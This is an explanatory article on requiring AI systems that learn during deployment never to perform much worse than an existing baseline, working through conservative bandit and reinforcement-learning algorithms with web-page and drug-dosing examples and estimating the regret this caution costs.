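# Never worse than the status quo as a deployment rule for AI systems that keep learning online

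## What does it mean to require a learning system never to do worse than the status quo?

An AI system learns online when it changes its behaviour based on data it gathers while people are using it. It has to try things whose results are unknown, and some will turn out worse than the practices they replaced. One proposed safeguard lets the system keep learning only while its performance stays at or near that of a baseline, meaning the existing policy, model or practice. The baseline might be a company's current web page or the model version already in service. In medicine it is usually the standard of care, the treatment that competent clinicians would ordinarily give.

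*Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) gives the rule in its general form: during learning, performance should be "almost never worse than the performance of the baseline itself". The rule is meant for fields such as digital marketing, healthcare, finance and robotics, where an organisation often has a well-tested method that is not the best available. Such a baseline is good enough to serve as a minimum but leaves the system something to learn.

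### Locked models and models that learn in use

Most AI products do not learn directly from the people who use them. A locked model does not change after release unless its maker issues a new version. A 2019 discussion paper from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, distinguishes locked algorithms from adaptive ones (*Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*). A locked algorithm gives the same result each time it receives the same input, while an adaptive algorithm changes through a defined learning process, so the same scan may produce one output in January and another in June.

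Large language models have mostly followed the locked pattern. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes their life cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (early 2026) explains that telling a chatbot it did a good job doesn't change its weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

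There are good reasons to freeze a model's weights at release. A released model comes with a benchmark report, a review by testers who tried to make it misbehave, integration tests and perhaps an outside sign-off. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that each of these refers to one specific set of weights, so after an update they no longer describe the model in use. According to Transformer, malicious users could also easily train an always-updating model to be racist, and well-meaning ones would probably make it forget its original training.

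Locking a system also has disadvantages, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. CodeBot was trained in January, so it has no information about a software library released in March, and it repeats the same mistake in a team's code even after a hundred corrections. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (Hatherley and Sparrow, 2022) describes how adaptation could instead give medicine a device that adjusts to one patient's physiology as it changes over a lifetime, or a risk model that fits the patients of one hospital.

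This division is not clean, because a system's behaviour can change while its weights do not. Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025), in *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, note that a language model can pick up a new task from examples in its prompt. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tests agents with frozen weights that learn from feedback after each task, such as a customer confirming that a problem is gone. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative treats this sort of memory separately, because an operator can delete a harmful document but cannot reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. That difference matters for repair, but a rule about performance should turn on whether the system treats people differently because of what it has gathered from earlier ones, as an agent with a growing memory does.

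### Why learning requires exploration

The standard mathematical model of learning by trial is the bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") and does not know which pays best. In each round, an algorithm chooses one option and receives a reward, a number that measures how well the choice turned out. The problem is hard because each round reveals only the reward of the chosen option, a point Slivkins (2024) stresses in *Exploration and Persuasion*. For example, a user's click on one web page does not show whether the user would also have clicked on a different one.

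An algorithm that always picks whatever looks best so far can get stuck. Slivkins shows this with two options whose payoffs are fixed but unknown. In an example with invented numbers, people expect option A to pay 60 and option B to pay 50. The first person takes A and gets 55. That is still more than the 50 they expect from B, so everyone afterwards takes A as well, and nobody discovers that B pays 90.

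The solution is exploration, which means choosing an action partly to learn how good it is. The coding tool Cursor does this to train Tab, a feature that suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab was handling more than 400 million requests a day when *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) described its training. The method lets the model vary its suggestions somewhat randomly, records which ones programmers accept, and makes that kind more likely.

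With Tab, a failed experiment briefly distracts a programmer. Elsewhere it can do much more harm, and the person harmed is rarely the one who benefits, because the harm is immediate while the benefits are spread over later users. Garcelon and colleagues start from the worry that a new recommender system may eventually outperform the old one but lose too many customers on the way. *Beyond ATE* (2025) adds that bad experiences during an experiment can do lasting damage to an organisation's reputation, and that users may stop trusting a superior AI system after one small visible mistake.

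Learning can also hurt people when nobody is experimenting on purpose. Hatherley and Sparrow describe a system for predicting deaths from pneumonia that rated asthmatic patients as low risk because of a true but misleading correlation in its training data. A system that keeps learning could acquire a similar error after release. It could also suffer catastrophic forgetting, where new learning overwrites old and performance suddenly collapses. A baseline rule has to handle both deliberate trials of options that prove poor and mistaken conclusions that a poor option is good.

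### Three kinds of change after release

"Learning after release" can mean updating after every interaction, retraining at intervals, or adopting a proposed new version. These differ mainly in where in the process someone can place a check.

Textbook bandit algorithms update after every interaction. So would the continually learning version of CodeBot, whose weights would change each time a programmer accepted, rejected or corrected a suggestion. Testers never have a finished version of such a system to examine, so the protection against doing worse than the status quo has to be built into the procedure that picks each action. In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judged that continual learning of this kind was still some way off for the most advanced models. According to Transformer, the closest thing already in wide use is social media feeds, which adapt to a user's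 interests in real time.

Under periodic retraining, the operator collects data from use for a while, trains on it, and releases the result. Tab received a new version every 1.5 to 2 hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor's larger coding model, Composer, received one as often as every five hours. Each version stays fixed until the next one arrives, so the operator has time to test an update before releasing it. The Composer team say that an update may be worse than its predecessor in unexpected ways, so they evaluate it first and release it only if they find no significant regression. The FDA paper likewise separates "learning", which determines how the algorithm will change, from "updating", which delivers the changed version to users.

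Adopting a proposed new version is a single decision. A developer builds a candidate, perhaps from data unrelated to current users, compares it with the model in service, and accepts or rejects it. When the Tab team wrote, most providers of large language models worked this way, releasing a named model every few months. Any exploration happens only during the candidate's trial.

How fast a system updates is a poor guide to whether anyone can reject a new version before it is deployed. Composer's five-hour cycle looks almost continuous from outside, but someone can reject the new version in every cycle. An algorithm that updates after each interaction offers no such opportunity, even if it serves only ten people a day.

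### A web page and a dose

*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) introduced the rule to bandit research with the example of Zonlex, an imaginary company that earns a small sum for every click on its landing page. Its engineers have refined the page over years, but the manager suspects that some alternative would earn significantly more and would like a bandit algorithm to find it. Zonlex needs cash to operate and cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its current revenue at any point. Standard bandit algorithms experiment "wildly" at first, so the exploration needed to find a better page could lose more than the company can afford.

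Companies usually handle this with an A/B test, which shows the new page to a small random share of visitors for a set period. If Zonlex sends 10% of its traffic to the new page, it cannot lose more than 10% of its revenue even if that page earns nothing. Wu and colleagues object that the test may take too long when two pages are nearly equal, and that stopping early gives up the possible improvement. *Beyond ATE* points out that a fixed split also keeps sending people to the inferior variant until the test ends, however clear the result has become. The manager wants a method that shifts traffic as evidence comes in without ever breaking the 10% limit.

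That limit is a baseline constraint, and the 10% is its tolerance, written α: the share of baseline performance that the system may lose while it learns. Suppose the existing page would bring in $1,000 a day. Zonlex must then have earned at least $9,000 after ten days and at least $90,000 after a hundred, and the requirement holds on every day in between. (Other versions of the rule apply the floor to each single decision and not to the running total, which is a much harsher demand.)

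Zonlex could be certain of meeting this floor if it limited new pages to a tenth of its traffic. It could also, as Wu and colleagues note, run only the old page until it had earned enough to meet the requirement for the rest of its five-year plan, whatever the new pages brought in. The first method learns slowly, and the second starts late. An algorithm can explore sooner by assuming that a new page will earn roughly what its early results suggest, but a run of lucky clicks can make a bad page look good. Its guarantee therefore comes with an error probability, δ, which limits the chance that the guarantee fails and is set in advance. If δ is 1%, the floor holds throughout the run with a probability of at least 99%. "Almost never worse" thus allows both a limited drop in performance and a small chance of a larger one.

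Ordinary learning algorithms break such floors, at least in simulation. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) studies algorithms that learn from comparisons between pairs of items, running each for 10,000 rounds on 50 simulated problems per setting. One unconstrained algorithm violated the baseline constraint in every setting of the reported sweeps, and another did so in all but the loosest. The versions with the constraint built in never violated it. The contrast partly reflects the set-up, since the experimenters tuned the conservative versions to respect the constraint and the others only to learn well, but it still shows that an algorithm tuned only to learn well will not stay above the floor by itself.

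The same ideas apply to a higher-stakes example, a hypothetical hospital that sets doses of a blood-thinning drug by a written protocol. Too low a dose allows clots, and too high a dose causes bleeding. Under the protocol, 60 of every 100 patients have a blood test in the target range a week later. The hospital is considering a software tool that recommends doses and adjusts its recommendations as results come in. The protocol is the baseline, and the reward is 1 for each patient whose test falls in the range and 0 for any other. With a tolerance of 5%, the tool must average at least 57 successes per 100 patients over everyone treated so far.

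Suppose the tool tries a new dosing rule on 20 patients and 13 of them land in the target range. That is 65%, which is better than the protocol, but the sample is small. A confidence interval is a range, computed from the data, that contains the true value with a stated high probability. Here the 95% interval runs from about 43% to 82%, and its lower end is far below the 57% that the hospital needs. If 1,300 of 2,000 patients had succeeded, the rate would still be 65%, but the interval would be roughly 63% to 67%. With a hundred times as many patients, the interval is about ten times narrower, because its width shrinks with the square root of the number of patients. The early patients therefore bear the risk when the hospital knows least about it.

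As well as staying at or above the floor, the system should keep its regret low. Regret is the reward lost compared with always taking the best available action. If the best possible dosing rule would succeed with 70 patients in 100 and the tool succeeds with 62, its regret over those hundred patients is 8, although it has beaten the protocol by 2. A hospital that never tries anything new satisfies the baseline constraint, but its regret grows by 10 with every hundred patients. Because the easiest way to satisfy the constraint is to learn nothing, Wu and colleagues look for algorithms that make regret as small as possible while still meeting it.

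### Why medicine is the natural comparison

Clinical researchers have faced this problem for much longer than software companies. They learn from the patients in a trial and owe them acceptable treatment at the same time. Slivkins traces the first motivation for bandit theory to the design of "ethical" medical trials, which would yield useful data while doing patients as little harm as possible.

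Under medical ethics, too, keeping to the status quo is not a safe default. *The ethical justification for inclusion of neonates in pragmatic randomized clinical trials* argues that academic medical centres have a duty to advance knowledge as well as to give the best care. It cites the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on people: "Even the best proven interventions must be evaluated continually". On that view, a hospital that never re-examines its dosing protocol is failing in one of its duties.

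Rosenthal and colleagues propose adaptive trials as a blueprint for medical AI. For more than thirty years, some early-stage trials have used statistical models that take in each new result and revise how the next patients are assigned. They regard this as already a form of online learning, with a small statistical model in place of a language model. The mathematics supports the analogy, but a product that learns in use may have none of the arrangements that surround a trial. A trial has a written protocol, a comparator that its investigators must defend, an end date and, normally, patients who have agreed to take part. Under trial ethics, investigators also consider whether experts are really uncertain about which treatment is better, a condition known as clinical equipoise that has no counterpart in the bandit problem.

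Learning algorithms have already run inside clinical trials. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (2025) describes LowSalt4Life 2, a trial of an app that helps people with high blood pressure eat less salt. One group received reminders timed by an algorithm that learned when a participant was likely to open the app within the next half hour. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024) describes another algorithm, Oralytics, whose designers specified in advance what the system would do if the learning software failed or sensor data did not arrive. They needed all three fallback methods and used one four times. Both trials are evidence that online learning can operate under a medical protocol. They are much weaker evidence about the dosing tool, because a badly timed reminder to open an app does a patient almost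 no harm.

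## Which forms of the promise can be kept, and how does an algorithm keep them?

"Never worse than the baseline" can mean several things. For the dosing tool, performance could be the number of patients whose blood tests actually landed in the target range, or the number expected from the doses the tool chose. The floor could apply to the running total over all patients so far, or to each patient separately.

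Four symbols help distinguish these versions. In round t, the system receives the reward rₜ, and the baseline would have received bₜ. The expected reward, meaning the average over many repetitions, is μₜ for the action the system chose and μ₀ for the baseline. As before, α is the tolerance and δ is the error probability.

| What must stay above the floor | Requirement in every round t | Can an algorithm keep it? |
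|---|---|---|
| Realized rewards, running total | r₁ + … + rₜ ≥ (1 − α)(b₁ + … + bₜ) | Only if the baseline's reward hardly varies |
| Expected rewards of the choices made, running total | μ₁ + … + μₜ ≥ (1 − α)μ₀t | Yes, with probability at least 1 − δ |
| The same total, averaged over all possible runs | E[μ₁ + … + μₜ] ≥ (1 − α)μ₀t | Yes |
| Expected reward of each decision | μₜ ≥ (1 − α)μ₀ | Yes, with high probability, if there is a safe way to vary the baseline |

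### Why the literal version fails

Most people would read the promise as the version in the first row, in which the system's actual results never fall far below what the baseline's would have been. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, call this desirable in principle but impossible, because even a system that follows the best possible policy from the start can get poor results by chance.

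Suppose the dosing tool already uses the ideal rule, which succeeds with 70 patients in 100, while the protocol succeeds with 60. If the two outcomes are independent, there is an 18% chance (30% × 60%) that the tool fails with the first patient where the protocol would have succeeded. The tool would then have broken the constraint after one patient, and no algorithm could have prevented it, because no dose had a better chance of success. The hospital would not find out, because it sees the result of only one dose per patient.

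The obvious repair is to add an allowance for luck. According to Garcelon and colleagues, the allowance would have to grow in proportion to √t, which makes the condition looser over time. But the allowance per patient shrinks. Under the protocol, the number of successes typically strays from its average by about 5 in 100 patients and about 49 in 10,000, so the allowance falls from 5% to about 0.5% per patient, and luck is mainly a problem early on. A hospital that uses only its own protocol and must show at least 57 successes per 100 patients has roughly a 24% chance of being below that floor after 100 patients, and a negligible chance after 10,000.

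Du, Wang and Huang (2020), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, get around the impossibility by assuming that the baseline yields a known, constant reward and that no reward falls below zero. Under these assumptions, their algorithm keeps the constraint on realized rewards with certainty. It adds up the rewards it has received and makes the next trial only if the total would still be above the floor if that trial yielded nothing. Otherwise it uses the baseline. Because this rule allows for the worst possible result, bad luck can't break the constraint. Wu and colleagues had used similar accounting for a setting in which an adversary picks the rewards of the alternatives.

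Du and colleagues have in mind a start-up that must meet its debts, or an investor who compares shares with a bank deposit, though their model doesn't allow shares to lose money. They can let the constant payment vary within a known range, as long as its lowest value is above zero. The dosing protocol doesn't meet this condition, because it may fail for any one patient. So the exception covers baselines such as fixed interest, but not most of those in medicine.

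### Judging the choices instead of the luck

The usual solution is to compare expected rewards, as in the second row of the table. The tool then has to choose doses that are good enough on average, and an unlucky patient doesn't count against it. An algorithm can keep this promise, but the promise doesn't protect a hospital whose patients do badly by chance after sound choices.

There are two ways to take the expectation. The main version in Wu and colleagues holds fixed the choices the algorithm actually made and averages only over luck in their results. Those choices depend on earlier results, which also involve luck, so this guarantee comes with an error probability, δ. The weaker version, in the third row, averages over every run the algorithm might have had, so many good runs can make up for one with terrible choices, even though a hospital has only one run. An algorithm that keeps the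 stronger version can also keep the weaker one over n rounds if it sets δ to 1/n and replaces the tolerance α with (α − δ)/(1 − δ). Over 10,000 rounds, a tolerance of 10% would become 9.991%.

The floor also need not apply in every round. If it applies only at the end, an algorithm can explore heavily at first and make up the loss later, but the early losses could bankrupt a company that needs revenue every day. Garcelon and colleagues' paper on bandits considers an intermediate version, in which a manager checks performance every few days and the algorithm has time between checks to recover from bad choices.

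### Conservative UCB, step by step

UCB ("upper confidence bound") is a standard bandit algorithm that always picks the option whose reward could plausibly be highest. An option can qualify because it has done well or because the algorithm has hardly tried it. Wu and colleagues add a safety check to this algorithm and call the result Conservative UCB. In the simplest case, the designer knows the baseline's expected reward from long use. Each round then goes as follows.

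1. For every alternative, compute the average reward so far and a confidence interval around it. An untried option has a lower bound of zero, because expected rewards lie between 0 and 1.
2. Take the option with the highest upper bound as the candidate.
3. Work out the lowest budget that the data allow if the candidate goes ahead. Count every past trial at its option's lower bound, every past baseline round at μ₀ and the candidate at its own lower bound. Then subtract the required minimum, (1 − α)μ₀t.
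4. If the result is zero or more, use the candidate.
5. Otherwise, use the baseline.

This procedure keeps the floor with probability at least 1 − δ, because with that probability all the confidence intervals contain the true values in every round. The true budget is then at least as large as the pessimistic figure from step 3, so no trial can push it below zero. Falling back is also safe, since a baseline round always adds αμ₀ to the budget. The proof doesn't depend on how candidates are chosen, so the floor would still hold if a worse method replaced UCB, although the system would learn less.

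### What one trial costs

If the baseline has an expected reward of 0.5 and the tolerance is 10%, the required minimum rises by 0.45 per round. Each baseline round earns 0.5, which adds 0.05 to the budget. A trial of an untried option counts as earning nothing, so it takes 0.45 out. The algorithm therefore needs nine baseline rounds for each trial.

| Tolerance α | A baseline round adds | A first trial costs | Baseline rounds per trial |
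|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.45 | 9 |
| 5% | 0.025 | 0.475 | 19 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.495 | 99 |

The number of baseline rounds needed before the first trial is (1 − α)/α, whatever the baseline earns. When the tolerance α is zero, baseline rounds build up no allowance for a loss, so the algorithm never makes that trial. A system that starts without data on the alternatives therefore can't learn online if it must never do worse than the status quo, even in expectation.

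At a tolerance of 10%, the algorithm starts by exploring in one round out of ten. A cautious A/B test would give the same share to a new web page, so at first the algorithm has no advantage. It can explore more often as evidence raises the lower bounds on the options' rewards. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, the baseline earns 0.5, the best of four alternatives earns 0.6 and the other three earn 0.4. With an error probability of 1% and the tighter of their two formulas for the intervals, the best option's lower bound is about 0.25 if it has averaged 0.6 over 100 trials. Another trial is then counted as falling 0.20 short of the required 0.45 per round, instead of the full 0.45, and four baseline rounds make up the shortfall. The algorithm also updates the credit for past trials, so those 100 trials, which originally counted as zero reward, now count as 25.

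After about 560 trials, the lower bound reaches 0.45, and the algorithm stops counting further trials of that option as losses. The option earns 0.6, so each trial had been adding 0.15 to the budget from the start. The algorithm recorded these gains as losses because it didn't know in advance which of the four options was the good one.

### Saving up before exploring

Zonlex's other option was to build up a surplus first and explore later. Wu and colleagues' version, BudgetFirst, plays the baseline until the surplus would cover the most that ordinary UCB could plausibly lose over the rest of the run, then switches to UCB without further checks. If that worst case is a loss of 300 and each baseline round adds 0.05 to the surplus, BudgetFirst plays the baseline for 6,000 rounds before exploring.

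Both methods keep reward at or above the promised floor. BudgetFirst requires the length of the run in advance, and it saves enough reward to cover a worst case that probably won't happen. Conservative UCB saves only enough for the next trial, so it can find a better option long before BudgetFirst has tried anything. If that option turns out well, the extra reward helps cover later trials. BudgetFirst therefore loses much more reward than Conservative UCB.

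Conservative UCB is more cautious than it needs to be, and Garcelon and colleagues identify two reasons in the bandit paper. Its lower bounds can be very loose, as in the example above. It also chooses only between the most optimistic option and the baseline, though a third option may be both safe and informative.

Their own algorithm replaces the lower bounds for past trials with the rewards it received, minus an allowance for luck. The allowance grows with the square root of the number of exploratory rounds, much like the slack that the literal constraint would have needed. It doesn't weaken the promise, because the algorithm subtracts it from its own estimate of past rewards and leaves the floor unchanged. The algorithm then picks the most promising option among those that pass the safety check, and uses the baseline only when no option passes or none looks better.

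### Unknown baselines and patients who differ

So far we have assumed that the baseline's expected reward is known. This is often reasonable, because an organisation has usually run its baseline for years. When it is unknown, Wu and colleagues estimate it along with the alternatives' rewards. They then count the alternatives at their lower bounds and set the required minimum from the baseline's upper bound. The first trial of an alternative doesn't depend on this estimate. With a tolerance of 10%, a system that has used the baseline in nine rounds out of ten meets the required minimum whatever the baseline earns.

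A more serious limitation is that the basic algorithm treats every round alike, whereas patients differ. A dose that suits a heavy 40-year-old may be dangerous for a frail 85-year-old. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extends the method to such cases. It describes each combination of patient and dose by a list of numbers, such as age, weight and milligrams. The expected reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, and the algorithm has to learn the weights. It can then use one patient's result to improve its estimates for similar patients.

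Their algorithm, CLUCB, follows the same steps but keeps one set of plausible weights, which contains the true weights with high probability, instead of a separate interval for each option. It finds the action that looks best under the most favourable weights in the set. It then checks the running total under the least favourable weights and uses the baseline if the total would be too low. The check applies the same weights to all the exploratory rounds, so it does not assume the worst about each patient independently.

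Kazerouni and colleagues point out that good data on the baseline do not reveal the weights. If a protocol has only ever given elderly patients 5 mg, its records show precisely how that dose performs but almost nothing about 7 mg. The organisation may therefore know its floor exactly and still know very little about how nearby alternatives to current practice would perform.

### A floor under every decision

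A cumulative constraint lets a system offset a poor choice for one patient with good results from earlier patients. After a thousand good results, the dosing tool could give the next person a dose that it predicts will fail, and the running total would still be above the floor. A per-decision constraint forbids this. With a tolerance of 5%, no patient may receive a dose whose expected success rate is below 57%, however well earlier patients did.

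*Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2019) introduced a constraint of this kind, requiring the expected reward at each stage to exceed a threshold with probability at least 1 − δ. If δ is 1% and applies to each stage separately, a thousand decisions may include about ten that break the rule. Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, make the stronger promise that, with high probability, no decision in the whole run breaks the rule.

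Their algorithm allows only actions that would meet the floor under every plausible set of weights. At the start there may be no such actions, and there is no accumulated surplus to draw on. Repeating the baseline is safe but may teach the system nothing new, so the algorithm changes the baseline slightly at random. If the protocol calls for 5 mg, the tool might give 5.1 mg to one patient and 4.9 mg to the next. When reward is a weighted sum of the features, a small enough change in the action changes the expected reward only slightly.

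The permitted changes are small. Suppose the baseline earns 0.5, the tolerance is 10% and the random component could earn as little as −1. The action can then be at most about 3% random, and the rest must be baseline. The algorithm keeps making these small variations until its data cover every direction in which actions can differ, and only then moves to the actions that look best.

This works for doses, prices and temperatures. The proof requires the available actions to form a convex set, which means that any blend of two actions is itself an action. Web pages and surgery don't generally meet this condition, because a page that is 97% the old design and 3% a random one usually doesn't exist, and a surgeon can't perform most of one operation and a little of another.

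In a clinical trial, the constraint sets a minimum for a treatment's expected reward, but a patient can still have a bad result from a treatment with good odds. Moradipari and colleagues therefore go too far when they say the constraint means that experimentation "does not cause harm to any single patient's health". The constraint does rule out knowingly giving someone worse odds than the tolerance allows for the sake of learning.

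Later papers extend the same constraint to groups of learners. In *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025), several agents share information only with their neighbours in a network, and each must meet the floor in every round. Lin and Moothedath (2026), in *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits*, let many related tasks learn from one another, as several hospital wards might. Their analysis assumes that the features of the chosen actions follow a bell-shaped distribution. They acknowledge that this holds during the first phase, when the algorithm chooses at random, but is restrictive afterwards, when it chooses deliberately.

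### When today's action changes tomorrow's situation

In a bandit problem, the system's actions don't change the conditions in later rounds, so going back to the baseline always restores the baseline's performance. Many real decisions do have lasting effects, and the standard model for them is a Markov decision process, in which each action earns a reward and also moves the system to a new state. Reinforcement learning is the study of how to learn in such settings.

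One test problem in Garcelon and colleagues is a warehouse that can hold six items. Each month a manager decides how many to order without knowing the demand. Suppose the baseline restocks to four, and an experiment fills the warehouse to six. The next month the system returns to the baseline, but it still has to pay to store the extra stock, which the baseline would never have ordered. In a bandit, a baseline round always adds to the budget, but here it may add nothing for a while because the baseline is starting from a state it would not have reached by itself. A drug that stays in the body for a week causes the same problem.

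The constraint is also harder to define. A policy's long-run average reward is easy to define, but it may differ greatly from what the policy earns in its first few months. An average over all possible runs would be fairer, but the system sees only one run and can't estimate that average well. Garcelon and colleagues instead consider the sequence of policies the system actually used. They require that the reward this sequence would earn on average from the same starting point be at least 1 − α times what the baseline would have earned from there.

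The CUCRL2 algorithm works in episodes. It uses the data so far to build a set of plausible models of the rewards and of how actions change the state, then finds the policy that does best under the most favourable model. Next, it estimates pessimistically what every policy used so far has earned, including an allowance for the state in which each one started. Because it will follow the new policy for a whole episode, it also needs to know in advance how long the episode could last, so it limits each episode to at most one step more than the previous one. If the new policy passes the test, the system follows it for the episode; otherwise, it follows the baseline.

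The guarantee assumes ergodicity, which here means that under any policy the system will eventually get from any state to any other. This is plausible in the warehouse, since customers will buy the extra stock sooner or later. But the assumption rules out mistakes that can't be undone, such as a patient's death or a customer who leaves for good, so the theorem doesn't cover the outcomes that make people want a baseline rule in the first place.

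The promise is much easier to keep when the problem restarts regularly. If each patient's course of treatment is one episode and the next patient starts afresh, the constraint becomes a sum over episodes and behaves much as it does in a bandit. A bad outcome may be permanent for the patient who suffers it, but it does not change the next patient's starting point.

Some algorithms go further and meet a limit in every episode. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, study limits on costs, such as the use of a scarce resource. The learner starts with a policy that stays within the limits with room to spare. Before each episode, it chooses randomly between this safe policy and a new one, with probabilities that keep the expected cost within the limit. If the limit is 10, the safe policy costs 8 and the new policy could cost as much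 as 16, the learner can use the new policy a quarter of the time, because three quarters of 8 plus a quarter of 16 is 10. If the safe policy costs 9.5, the learner can use the new one in less than 8% of episodes.

A wider safety margin therefore allows faster learning. Zuo and Stradi's algorithm uses this by first searching for a safe policy with a wider margin, staying within the limits as it searches, and then exploring from there. Their lottery meets the limit in every episode only in expectation, meaning on average over the possible draws. Once the draw is made, some episodes run entirely under a policy that may exceed the limit. That may be acceptable for electricity use, but a patient who drew the untested policy could reasonably say that the limit did not protect them.

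### Learning from comparisons

Many AI systems learn from people's preferences between two answers, without numerical scores. A preference shows which answer is better but not how good either one is, which undermines a floor set as a percentage of the baseline's value. Suppose the baseline has a value of 10 and a new answer has a value of 9, so the new answer is worth 90% of the baseline. Adding 100 to both values would not change people's choices between them, but the new answer would then be worth more than 99% of the baseline.

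*Conservative Dueling Bandits* solves this by scoring each item on its probability of beating the best item available. The best item scores one half because it would beat itself half the time. In each round the system shows the user two items, and the constraint applies to the one with the higher score. The running total of these higher scores must be at least 1 − α times the baseline's total.

CLUCB's safety check does not carry over to learning from comparisons. Comparisons can leave the overall level of quality uncertain no matter how many the system collects, so a pessimistic estimate of total quality may never improve. The paper gives an example in which the unmodified check leads to losses that grow in proportion to time, even with exact knowledge of the baseline's values. The new algorithm uses only differences in quality. It calculates how far below the best item the proposed pair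 could be, converts that gap into a minimum score and uses that score to check the budget.

The fallback also has to change, because showing the baseline next to itself gives a random result from which the system learns nothing. The algorithm instead shows the baseline next to whichever promising item would be most informative. Only the better of the two items counts, so the pair is safe however bad the second item is, and the system keeps learning even after its budget runs out.

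This is an elegant solution for search results or draft replies, where the user can ignore the worse option, but it relies on someone to choose the better one. The dosing tool can't give a patient two doses and count only the better one. A user who asks a chatbot a medical question may be unable to tell which of two answers is dangerous. The paper leaves open a stricter version that would apply to every displayed pair, and a version for sequential decisions.

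### A limit on the total loss

A percentage tolerance permits a loss that grows for as long as the system runs. If the status quo earns $1,000 a day, Zonlex's 10% tolerance allows a shortfall of $100,000 after a thousand days. An additive bound limits the total shortfall instead.

Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) prove in *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* that the expected total shortfall against the baseline can be kept to at most logarithmic growth over time. If a round can lose at most 1 and the baseline tries each option at least a tenth of the time, their formula limits this shortfall to 36 after a thousand rounds and 56 after a million. With a baseline reward of 0.5 per round, a 10% tolerance would allow shortfalls of 50 and 50,000.

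The algorithm, DUET, divides its choices between the baseline and a learner, starting with equal shares. When the learner has clearly outperformed the baseline, DUET doubles the learner's share, and the gains so far cover what the learner might lose with the larger share. If the learner falls too far behind the best fixed option, DUET starts again with a new learner, a smaller starting share and a larger allowance for error. DUET doesn't require stable conditions, so the bound holds even if an adversary sets each round's losses after seeing everything that has happened so far.

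However, the baseline must already try every option. Zonlex's single landing page does not qualify, and neither does a protocol that always gives the same dose. The requirement is milder when choices consist of parts. A delivery company's baseline, for example, must use every road but not every route. Hu and colleagues show that without such coverage, a logarithmic limit on the shortfall can make it impossible to learn the best option at a reasonable rate. The bound also holds only on average at any given time, so a particular run may lose more. The bound suits organisations whose practice already varies, such as a hospital where different doctors habitually prescribe different doses.

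### What the proofs take for granted

All these guarantees cover only the reward that the algorithm measures. The dosing tool's reward is whether a blood test is in the target range after a week. If a new dosing rule improves the test results but causes more bleeding a month later, the tool can satisfy its constraint while patients get worse.

The standard algorithms also assume that each result arrives before the next decision. If a blood test takes a week, a hospital that treats thirty patients a week will have chosen thirty doses before the first result comes back. Delay alone slows Conservative UCB more than it endangers the floor, because the algorithm can count a pending trial at its current lower bound. Missing results are worse because they can make a dose look better than it is. If patients who bleed go to a different hospital and never return for the test, the lower bound calculated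 from the remaining results may be higher than the dose's true average performance.

The guarantees of Conservative UCB, CLUCB and CUCRL2 also require conditions to stay the same, because these algorithms combine old and new results. If a dosing rule worked well last year but has since stopped working, last year's successes keep its lower bound too high. The versions that allow an adversary drop this assumption for the alternatives, but the one by Wu and colleagues still needs a baseline with a fixed reward.

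Finally, the confidence intervals must be valid, which requires correct assumptions about the noise and, in CLUCB, a reward that is a weighted sum of the chosen features. The theoretical intervals are often so wide that researchers shrink them in practice. In one set of experiments in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, the conservative algorithm used a confidence radius 5% as large as the one in the proof. The paper says that the theory does not cover this setting and that the evidence for safety is empirical. The error probability δ accounts for bad luck in the data when the model is right, but not for the chance that the model is wrong, which may be much larger than 1% for a new drug or a new kind of user.

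## What does the caution cost?

Each time a learning system falls back on the baseline, it may be passing up a better option. The added regret from a baseline constraint is the number of extra baseline rounds it requires multiplied by the regret in each.

### Adding to regret or multiplying it

Without a constraint, the regret of UCB after n rounds is at most of order √(nKL), where K is the number of alternatives to the baseline and L is a factor that reflects the width of the confidence intervals and grows very slowly with n. Wu and colleagues prove that Conservative UCB adds regret of at most order KL/(αμ₀).

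This extra term comes from the budget. Suppose an alternative is worse than the best option by a gap Δ. UCB needs about L/Δ² trials to rule it out, and each trial loses about Δ, so the alternative uses up about L/Δ of the budget. A very bad option therefore uses up less than a slightly bad one, because UCB rules it out in fewer trials. Each baseline round puts αμ₀ back into the budget, so the algorithm needs about L/(Δαμ₀) baseline rounds. Each of these rounds loses Δ₀, the baseline's gap to the best option. If the alternative is worse than the baseline, Δ₀ is smaller than Δ, and the loss comes to less than L/(αμ₀). Adding this up over K alternatives gives the formula.

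The surplus that BudgetFirst builds up before exploring grows with √n, so its bound is the usual one multiplied by 1/(αμ₀), rather than the usual one plus an extra term. For a baseline that succeeds 60% of the time (μ₀ = 0.6) and a tolerance of 5% (α = 0.05), the multiplier is about 33.

The table applies the additive formula to the dosing tool with four new rules to test, leaving out L and the constants. The third column shows how many patients the tool must dose before the ordinary loss from learning, √(Kn), exceeds the loss from caution.

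| Tolerance α | Extra regret, K/(αμ₀) | Patients before ordinary regret exceeds it | Time at 30 patients a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67 | 1,100 | 9 months |
| 5% | 133 | 4,400 | 3 years |
| 2.5% | 267 | 17,800 | 11 years |
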